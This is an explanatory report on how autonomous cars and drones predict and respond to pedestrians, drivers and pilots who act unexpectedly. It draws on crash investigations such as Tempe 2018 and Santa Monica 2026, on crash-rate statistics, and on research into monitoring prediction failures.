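# How autonomous vehicles and aircraft should respond when nearby humans act unpredictably

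## What counts as unpredictable behaviour, and what can the machine do about it?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry that can drive without a human driver for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city in ordinary weather. An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies with no pilot on board. A pilot may control it from a ground station, or it may fly itself. Some drones are small multirotors, which use several propellers to stay in the air, while others have wings and fly like aeroplanes.

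Autonomous vehicles and aircraft cannot control the pedestrians, drivers, police officers and pilots around them, so their software forecasts what each person will do over the next few seconds. It picks a movement that suits the forecast, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later. The forecast is usually good enough. But sometimes a pedestrian turns round, a driver reverses, or a pilot turns the wrong way, and the machine is then following a plan based on a wrong forecast.

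### A pedestrian turns back

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction. A woman steps off the kerb on the car's side and walks across its lane. When the car is 25 metres, or three seconds, away, she is half a metre past the centre line and the car is on course to pass behind her. Then she notices a van coming fast in the far lane and steps back.

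*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists retreating to the kerb and stepping back from danger among the well-documented habits that a simulated pedestrian should reproduce. Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) measured such retreats in *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*. They had 22 volunteers cross a virtual-reality road, sent a car at them suddenly, and recorded 40 encounters. Volunteers backed away or stopped short of the lane in 13 encounters, ran forward in 9, and did not react in 16 because they never noticed the car. Those who backed out of the lane had been walking at about 1 metre per second. They slowed down for about 0.73 seconds, then moved backwards at about the same speed. Real retreats may be faster, since Wang and colleagues give their simulated pedestrian a backing speed of 2 metres per second.

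*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical self-driving design as four modules in sequence. Perception uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Here it detects a pedestrian just past the centre line, heading away. Prediction forecasts her movement over several seconds, usually as several weighted paths. Suppose it gives 95% to walking on, 4% to stopping and 1% to turning back. Planning then selects the car's own trajectory, which is its position and speed at each moment. In this case, the car will pass behind her at a steady 30 km/h. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

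When she turns, she keeps moving forwards for the first few tenths of a second, only more slowly, as she might if she were glancing at a phone. If the forecast stays at "walking on", it puts her three and a half metres beyond the centre line when the car arrives. At the speeds Nie and colleagues measured, she will actually be in the middle of the car's lane. If the car starts braking firmly (5 metres per second squared) half a second after she turns, it stops with 14 metres to spare. If it starts after two seconds, the margin is little more than one metre. The margin therefore depends on how soon the software can detect that its forecast has failed, which is a research problem of its own. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) reports a case in which a pedestrian's movement changed abruptly as the car approached and the model got the person's intention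 wrong.

Newer systems separate the modules less sharply but still carry out the same steps. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Waymo, which runs the best-known American robotaxi service, describes one large model that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories. The model also has a slower component, a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control. They might help with an officer's hand signals, but the faster component has to handle a woman who reverses direction in under a second.

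The car's behaviour can also affect the pedestrian's. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, 9 of them involving autonomous vehicles, although the dataset contained few such vehicles. In several cases, people slowed down even though the autonomous vehicle did nothing sudden. The paper suggests that they took its steady speed as a refusal to yield. This is a plausible guess about what people were thinking, based on a handful of speed traces. A car that holds its speed because it predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking may therefore contribute to the pedestrian's hesitation.

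### Four things the word covers

Whether an act is surprising depends on who was predicting it. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, make this exact with surprisal, a measure from information theory. For an event x and an observer whose beliefs are the probability distribution P,

S(x; P) = −log P(x).

The less likely the observer thought the event was, the higher the number. The forecast above gave the woman a 1% chance of turning back, so her doing so scores 6.6 bits, using logarithms to base 2. A forecaster that had taken the speeding van into account might have given it a 30% chance, and the same step back would then score 1.7 bits. She behaved the same way in both cases, so whether behaviour is unpredictable depends on the predictor as well as the person. The word "unpredictable" covers at least four different situations.

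Some acts are lawful but rare. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a predictor built for unusual events, but it still forecast forward motion for a vehicle that was reversing along a two-way road. A fleet encounters rare events more often than a single driver does. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, so they should encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week.

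Rule-breaking is different because it can be common. City traffic data used to train a predictor will include many people crossing on red. Problems arise when the planner relies on everyone obeying the law. Human drivers can make the same mistake. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, a study of crossings in Strasbourg and Nagoya, points out that drivers may take less care when pedestrians cross on red because the drivers have the right of way.

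Behaviour can also be unpredictable because it was absent from the model's training data. Engineers call the difference between training situations and present ones distribution shift. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and Abdul Hafez, 2025) tested leading predictors of pedestrian intention on Indian street scenes and found that performance fell by up to 15%, although the pedestrians were behaving as people there ordinarily do. Simulation tests can miss the same weakness. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that puts realistic human movement into a driving simulator, revealed failures in a driving model that had scored well on the simulator's standard ranking, especially when people started to cross from unusual places.

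Finally, some people deliberately exploit the machine's behaviour. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports on a man in Denver who traps Waymo's vehicles by pulling his car in front of them and surrounding them with cones, which the software treats as marking no-go zones. He also throws eggs at them. Police attribute around 30 incidents to him since September 2026, according to Stumpf. Predicting his movements better would not free the car, because he already knows how it will react. Pedestrians can exploit a vehicle's caution in a milder and probably more common way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argue that if vehicles always yield, pedestrians learn to assert priority every time.

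The woman in the street could fall under any of these categories. Turning back is lawful but unusual. If she had set out on a red signal, she would also be breaking a rule. If developers had trained the car only on simulated pedestrians that never retreat, it would be facing distribution shift. She might also be turning back to see the car brake. The long-term remedies depend on the category, with more data for rare events, for example, and more pessimistic planning for rule-breaking. In the three seconds available, though, the car has to respond without knowing which category applies.

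### Three policies

The machine can defer, letting the other party go first or following their instruction, whatever its own plan was. It can act conservatively by widening margins, slowing down or stopping, so that its plan stays safe under more of the things a person might do. It can also keep optimising, choosing the action with the best expected outcome based on a revised prediction of what the person will do.

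Under a policy of deferring, the car brakes once the woman has stepped back into the lane and waits until she has gone, even if she hesitates. Under a conservative policy, her most likely path matters little, because the planner looks for a speed from which the car could stop whether she retreats, stands still or runs on. The car therefore brakes under this policy too.

Optimising means choosing the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the revised forecast gives a 60% chance that driving on would hit her, and the vehicle assigns a penalty of 3 units to a three-second delay and a million to hitting her. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 600,000 units, compared with 3 for braking. With these values, and assuming that braking prevents the collision, braking is better whenever the chance that driving on would hit her exceeds three in a million.

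So all three policies make the car brake, and a bystander could not tell which one it was running. They lead to the same action because they cover different questions (who goes first, how much margin to leave, how to compare the options), and one manoeuvre can satisfy them all. A single incident in which a car stopped is therefore poor evidence for any of the three.

The three approaches lead to different actions a moment later. Suppose the woman gets back to the kerb, stands there and waves the car through. A deferring car drives on because she has told it to. A conservative car stays where it is or creeps forward because she has already changed her mind once. An optimising car goes when it estimates that the chance of her stepping out again is low enough, so it will go wrong if the estimate is poor. A car can also be too cautious. In the *HABIT* tests, driving models braked too much for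 pedestrians who were just standing around.

Real planners mix the policies, sometimes without anyone having chosen to. Naumann (2020), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*, notes that many planners compute a single trajectory and correct wrong forecasts by replanning, yet become over-cautious when uncertainty is large. The same software therefore shifts from optimising to conservatism as its forecasts become less certain. Naumann's own method for a narrow passage where nobody has right of way makes the switch explicit. The car works out the best joint solution for everyone and follows it if it is unambiguous. Meanwhile, it checks whether the other drivers are behaving as the solution assumes and switches to a conservative fallback if they are not. Waymo's validation layer plays a similar role. The learned planner proposes a path, and the layer acts as a "hard backstop"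 if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

### Machines that can stop, and machines that cannot

In the street, every policy could brake as a last resort. A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in under two seconds and stay stopped for as long as necessary. Standards for automated driving build on this with the idea of a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or an automated driving system (ADS) reaches to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Its examples of why a trip might not continue include mechanical breakdown, failure of the ADS, and leaving the conditions for which the system was designed.

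Braking for the woman does not count, since the car drives on afterwards. But the term's use has broadened. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that slow down, pull over, stop and switch on their hazard lights whenever uncertainty arises. It includes cases where the stop itself did harm, such as by blocking an ambulance.

It is also unclear what sort of stop counts as a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, the main engineering standard, the answer varies with the failure and the circumstances. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this makes the minimal risk condition whatever state the system can manage. It proposes separating the attainable condition from the expected one. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in a live lane may be the best the ADS can attain, but a working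 ADS would have reached the shoulder, so the system has failed. Regulators have been changing their wording too. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the UN's regulation on automated driving replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

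Aircraft have fewer fallback options than ground vehicles. A multirotor can stop and hover, but hovering drains the battery and does not move it out of the path of an approaching aeroplane. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving, because below a certain airspeed its wings cannot produce enough lift and it stalls. At 100 knots it covers about 50 metres every second. It can defer to another aircraft by turning to pass behind it, or act conservatively by turning, climbing or descending earlier and further than the forecast requires.

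In crewed aviation, this task belongs to the pilot. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains that International Civil Aviation Organization rules make the pilot in command responsible for keeping well clear of other traffic and avoiding collisions. Pilots must watch for traffic even when air traffic control is separating aircraft. They call this "see and avoid". Pilots judge for themselves what counts as "well clear", but drone standards have had to define it numerically.

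See and avoid has limits even with a pilot on board. *DANTi*, by Chamberlain, Consiglio and Muñoz, cites 112 reports of mid-air collisions in United States records between January 2000 and June 2010, excluding balloons. It also describes how a fast low-wing aeroplane can descend onto a slower high-wing one as both approach a runway, because each aircraft's structure blocks its pilot's view of the other.

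A drone has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so a detect and avoid (DAA) system uses sensors to find them and software to work out how to stay clear of them. The NASA software that Chamberlain and colleagues tested in a crewed aircraft gives the pilot ranges of headings, airspeeds and climb or descent rates that will keep the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) well clear of the intruder (the other aircraft). The options do not include stopping. In one of their test flights, two aircraft approached each other head-on. A small turn to the right, a larger turn to the left, or a sufficient climb or descent would have kept them apart. Changing speed, which was all the car in the street needed to do, would not have worked.

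## What happens on the road when people do the unexpected?

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) without having braked for her. She had kept walking, and the car had 5.6 seconds to respond, compared with three seconds in the example of the woman who turned back. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

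### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm, the woman was pushing a bicycle across several lanes of a road with street lighting, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. Its sensors detected the woman early, but the software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
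| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
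| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could give an object newly classified as a "bicycle" in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane, but it gave an "unknown object" no goal and so treated it as stationary. The woman's steady sideways movement was the best evidence that she was about to enter the car's lane, and the software discarded the record of it several times in four seconds.

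The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Her crossing was therefore a common kind of rule-breaking, and the system found it unpredictable only because its designers had not accounted for it.

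By a rough calculation, a correct forecast even 2.5 seconds before impact would have let the car stop in time without an emergency manoeuvre. Uber limited both automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, and it was then about 48 metres from the point of impact.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within its braking limits. That triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human driver took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert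 and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The design therefore relied on the supervisor, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

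Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and brake without the one-second wait. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

### Santa Monica, 2026

In Santa Monica, California, parked or queuing vehicles hid a child until moments before a Waymo robotaxi hit her, so better forecasting of what a visible person will do would have helped much less. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video to describe the events. At about 8:30 am on 23 January, the empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got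 out of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. It also said its system reacted faster than a human would have, Carscoops reported. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The claim is plausible, because a driver braking equally hard would only have to start about a quarter of a second later to account for the difference in speed.

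But slowing by 2 mph before she appeared could have done more than the fast reaction did. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square by 253 (17² − 6²), which is more than 15² (225), so a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her.

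The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is investigating this earlier stage. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also covers whether the car kept to speed limits and what it did after the impact.

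The speed limit complicates the answer, because the NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. At 17 mph it would have covered those 12 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the argument holds unless the car sped up after leaving the slower zone. The NTSB's preliminary account does not settle this and gives no probable cause. It does correct NHTSA's first description, in which the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The video shows a queue at a stop sign instead. A planner might reasonably allow for children getting out of a car in either situation.

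### What the crash reports contain

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, named companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), they must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object.

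Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash. The data no longer include light bumps from other drivers into stopped robotaxis, but they still include light bumps by robotaxis. Differences in the proportions before and after that date therefore partly reflect the change in the rules.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the crash reports alone cannot give a crash rate. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, may ask NHTSA to keep them confidential, and must file before they have verified the facts. The reports omit near misses. The form also has no field for sudden actions by other road users, so the reports contain no official count of crashes involving such actions. The closest substitutes are the records of which vehicle struck the other and whether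 the automated one was moving.

### Who hits whom

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers 2,450 separate incidents from the files, which run to August 2026. Its comparisons with human drivers use only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ends there. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit someone from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal.

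Robotaxis were also often stationary in other types of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven vehicle in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. In rear-end crashes, however, the automated vehicle was stationary less often than the human-driven vehicle (52% compared with 65%).

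These figures do not show that the other driver was always to blame. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly for no good reason may get hit from behind, and the files would still list it as the struck vehicle. Jang considers this possibility and finds no sign of it, because robotaxis were not unusually likely to be stationary in rear-end crashes. This evidence is weak, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving. Abrupt braking would therefore lower the share of robotaxis that were stationary when hit, and that share is lower than for human drivers.

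The companies' descriptions also favour their own vehicles. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, the model identified it as the striking vehicle only 7 times. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact. The same pattern appeared earlier in Uber's testing. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of the 37 incidents that Uber's cars had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash.

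Sometimes the robotaxi could have done very little to avoid a crash. On 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at a junction in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them and pushed it into the other, according to local reports collected in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, and police said speed may have been a factor. In Scottsdale in June, an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and hit the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Waymo's federal filing, reproduced by The Machine Record.

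Yielding does not always help a moving car either. In September, an SUV crossed a Los Angeles junction on the wrong side of the road. According to Waymo's filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the robotaxi slowed to give way, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

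Waymo publishes its mileage, so people can calculate a crash rate. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
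|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these differences, which can be roughly checked using its published rates. Those rates correspond to three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the counts are about 183 and 1,023, and the interval is about 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

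The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than expected and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones (88 instead of 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. Other drivers do most of the striking in Jang's rear-end data, so many of the remaining crashes are probably people running into Waymo's cars.

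The fairness of the benchmark is a bigger concern than chance. The benchmark raises the human injury figures to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, but Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. The benchmark also includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, so beating it does not show that the car outperforms a sober, attentive driver. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

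Empty cars also skew injury comparisons. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, whereas Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving automated vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven ones. Counting only occupied automated vehicles raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the gap. The same effect presumably makes Waymo's injury figures look better. Airbag deployments depend less on who is aboard, and they fell by the same 82%, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

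Waymo's cars also did better than human drivers in studies using other data. Jang reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of the general driving population and 90% lower than those of people driving the latest cars with modern safety features. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out that comparison together, so it is not fully independent.

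### What the totals miss

A fleet can be very safe on average and still handle a rare situation badly. Suppose a car encounters some unusual human behaviour once in ten million miles. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times. Causing an injury in a third of those encounters would be a terrible record, but the nine extra crashes would have changed the overall reduction in injury crashes by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

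The totals miss some dangerous behaviour because nobody gets hit. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out a fault, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that could send its cars into motorway work zones at speed. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one between two other drivers swerving to avoid it.

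It is also hard to tell from totals why a crash happened or what the car did next. Waymo's data include seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and the Santa Monica collision is presumably one of them. It counts the same whether the car approached too fast or did everything possible to avoid the crash. The 2023 collision in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over would also count as one crash, even though what the car did after the first impact added to her injuries.

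## Can the machine tell that its prediction of a person has failed?

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software repeatedly mispredicted the woman's path. A program that compared each prediction with her next position could have detected the errors. Researchers have built several kinds of monitor for this purpose. They catch many failures, but they can be slow and raise many false alarms, so a car cannot rely on them alone.

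### How a predictor works and how researchers score it

A modern predictor is a neural network that learns from recordings of real traffic. Its input is the recent movement of each nearby road user, often just the last second, and a map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights. In training, the network predicts what happens next in each recording, and an algorithm adjusts it to assign a higher probability to what actually happened.

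The Waymo predictor that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used produces a set of possible paths, each with a probability. For each moment along a path, it represents the person's possible positions as a two-dimensional bell curve, which is wider for moments further in the future. Adding the curves for one moment, each weighted by the probability of its path, gives how likely the person is to be at each position then.

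Average displacement error is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions over the whole forecast. Final displacement error is the distance at the last moment, T. Because predictors offer several paths, benchmarks usually score only the one closest to the truth, often out of six:

minFDE₆ = the smallest of |forecast position on path k at T − true position at T|, for k = 1 to 6.

The miss rate is the share of scenes in which none of the paths comes within a set distance of the truth.

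Under this scoring, a forecast that gives the woman a 1% chance of turning back can score almost no error if she does, although the planner had little reason to prepare for that path. A variant called BrierFDE adds (1 − p)² to the error, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the closest path. In this case it adds 0.98. Forecasting more paths can also improve the score. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out that methods generating 30 candidates have a built-in advantage on such scores.

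### Accuracy in unfamiliar scenes

Researchers often split their recordings at random, so the test scenes resemble the training scenes. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the test scenes differ from the training scenes. They took about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and kept about 15% for testing, all from one extreme of a given property.

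In one test, the researchers held back the scenes with the most background agents, which are road users that human annotators had not marked as influencing the recording car. They then deleted those agents from the test scenes, which ideally would not change the forecasts. In another test, they held back the scenes with the highest safety relevance, where other road users' movements conflicted most with the car's path. In the last, they held back scenes with unusual road layouts.

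The four models were AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a reduced version of MTR (27.2 million). The table averages their percentage changes between familiar and held-out scenes.

| Held-out scenes | Final displacement error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.4% | +2% | +1% |
| Most background agents, then deleted | +23% | +30% | −24% |
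| Highest safety relevance | +13% | +1% | +30% |
| Unusual road layouts | +17% | +9% | −5% |

The paper's own average increases for the background-agents test are slightly lower, at 21% for final displacement error and 26% for miss rate. They include a naive reference model that uses only the past movement of the vehicle it is forecasting. Wayformer had the smallest errors of the four models, but its final displacement error rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, and its miss rate from 41% to 54%.

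The collision rate fell in that test mainly because deleting road users left fewer to hit. The rate counts scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of where another road user really went. The naive model receives no data on other road users, so it cannot have become better at avoiding them, yet its collision rate fell by 12%. AutoBot was the exception, with a 12% rise in collisions. The naive model's final displacement error also rose by 12%, although the deletions did not affect its input, so some of the other models' extra error probably comes from the held-out scenes being harder to forecast.

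The safety-relevance result is more worrying because predicted paths ran into other road users 30% more often, even though the miss rate hardly changed. A predictor can stay nearly as accurate on the usual measures while making more of the errors that matter for safety. None of these tests isolates people who change their minds, so they provide little evidence of how the models would handle a pedestrian who turns back.

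### Disagreement, surprise and gradients

All these scores require the true future, which a moving car does not have. One substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. Researchers call this an ensemble. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) splits an ensemble's uncertainty about a pedestrian into two parts:

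total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts.

The first part represents noise in human movement, and the second represents disagreement between the networks. Suppose five networks predict how far past the centre line the woman will be in two seconds. Four predict 3 metres, and one predicts −1 metre, which is back in the car's lane. If each network's variance is 0.25 square metres, the total variance is 2.81, of which 2.56 comes from disagreement.

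Ensembles fail when the networks agree on a wrong answer, which is likely if they were all trained on data in which nobody turned back. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes this problem in networks that replace engineering simulations. On motorways, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that regions based on the networks' disagreement contained the true position far less often than the intended 95%, partly because those ensembles left out the noise term.

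Measures of surprise compare a forecast with what happened next. Surprisal gives even the most likely outcome a score above zero. For continuous positions, it also depends on how finely the software divides up the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose residual information:

R(x; P) = log(highest probability of any outcome ÷ P(x)).

This is zero when the most likely outcome happens. In the example, turning back scores almost the same as it did under surprisal, because walking on was close to certain.

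Their other measure, antithesis, compares an old forecast with a new one for the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that were unlikely before and have become more likely. It can rise early, because a person who brakes or turns changes the forecast before moving far from the expected path. But it works only if the predictor revises its forecast. If the software keeps predicting that the woman will walk on, antithesis stays near zero while she walks into the car's lane. The paper demonstrates the measures on two real incidents, a sudden cut-in and a sudden stop, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

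De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, test the predictor on movement that the car has already recorded, so the car can calculate the error immediately instead of waiting to see what the person does next. They split this movement into an early half and a late half. They then freeze the part of the predictor that interprets movement and train a new output network to forecast the late half from the early half.

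The warning score comes from the gradient of that error, which measures how much the error would change if the network's internal representation changed slightly. A large gradient suggests that the representation would have to change a lot to fit what the person did. The error alone was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

De Vita and colleagues measure how often a method scores a random unfamiliar scene higher than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. On recordings with new cities and weather, their method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and between 51% and 53% for the others, including ensembles of five networks. Their method still ranked 29% of pairs the wrong way round. It also detects unfamiliar surroundings rather than unexpected behavior, so it may miss a pedestrian who turns back on a familiar street.

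On another dataset, Argoverse, the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and later tried to detect them. They report scores of 70% to 79%, but the results were unstable, and the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. They attribute this to poor training after removing so much data. Designers of an onboard monitor would need to know in advance whether large or small gradients meant trouble.

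The method did best in a driving simulator. One second before a crash, it separated crashes from safe driving with a score of 96.1% at intersections, 95.8% at roundabouts and 99.9% in merges. A standard alternative, which tries to reconstruct the observed movement, scored 64.3%, 85.1% and 99.9%. Calculating the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But the monitor was trained on collision-free driving, and vehicles one second from a crash are often already in positions that never occur in safe driving. It may therefore have been detecting the approaching crash more than a failed prediction.

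### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound on the next one. An engineer records the errors of n earlier forecasts, sorts them, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. With 99 errors and an α of 5%, that is the 95th smallest. If it is 1.2 metres, the car keeps clear of a circle with that radius around the person's predicted position. The guarantee is

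P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α,

where q is the radius.

*CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots moving through crowds, explains that the method does not require the errors to follow any particular distribution. If the predictor is poor, the circles are larger. But the new error must be exchangeable with the old ones, which means it is equally likely to have any rank among them. A change of city, weather or behaviour can break that assumption.

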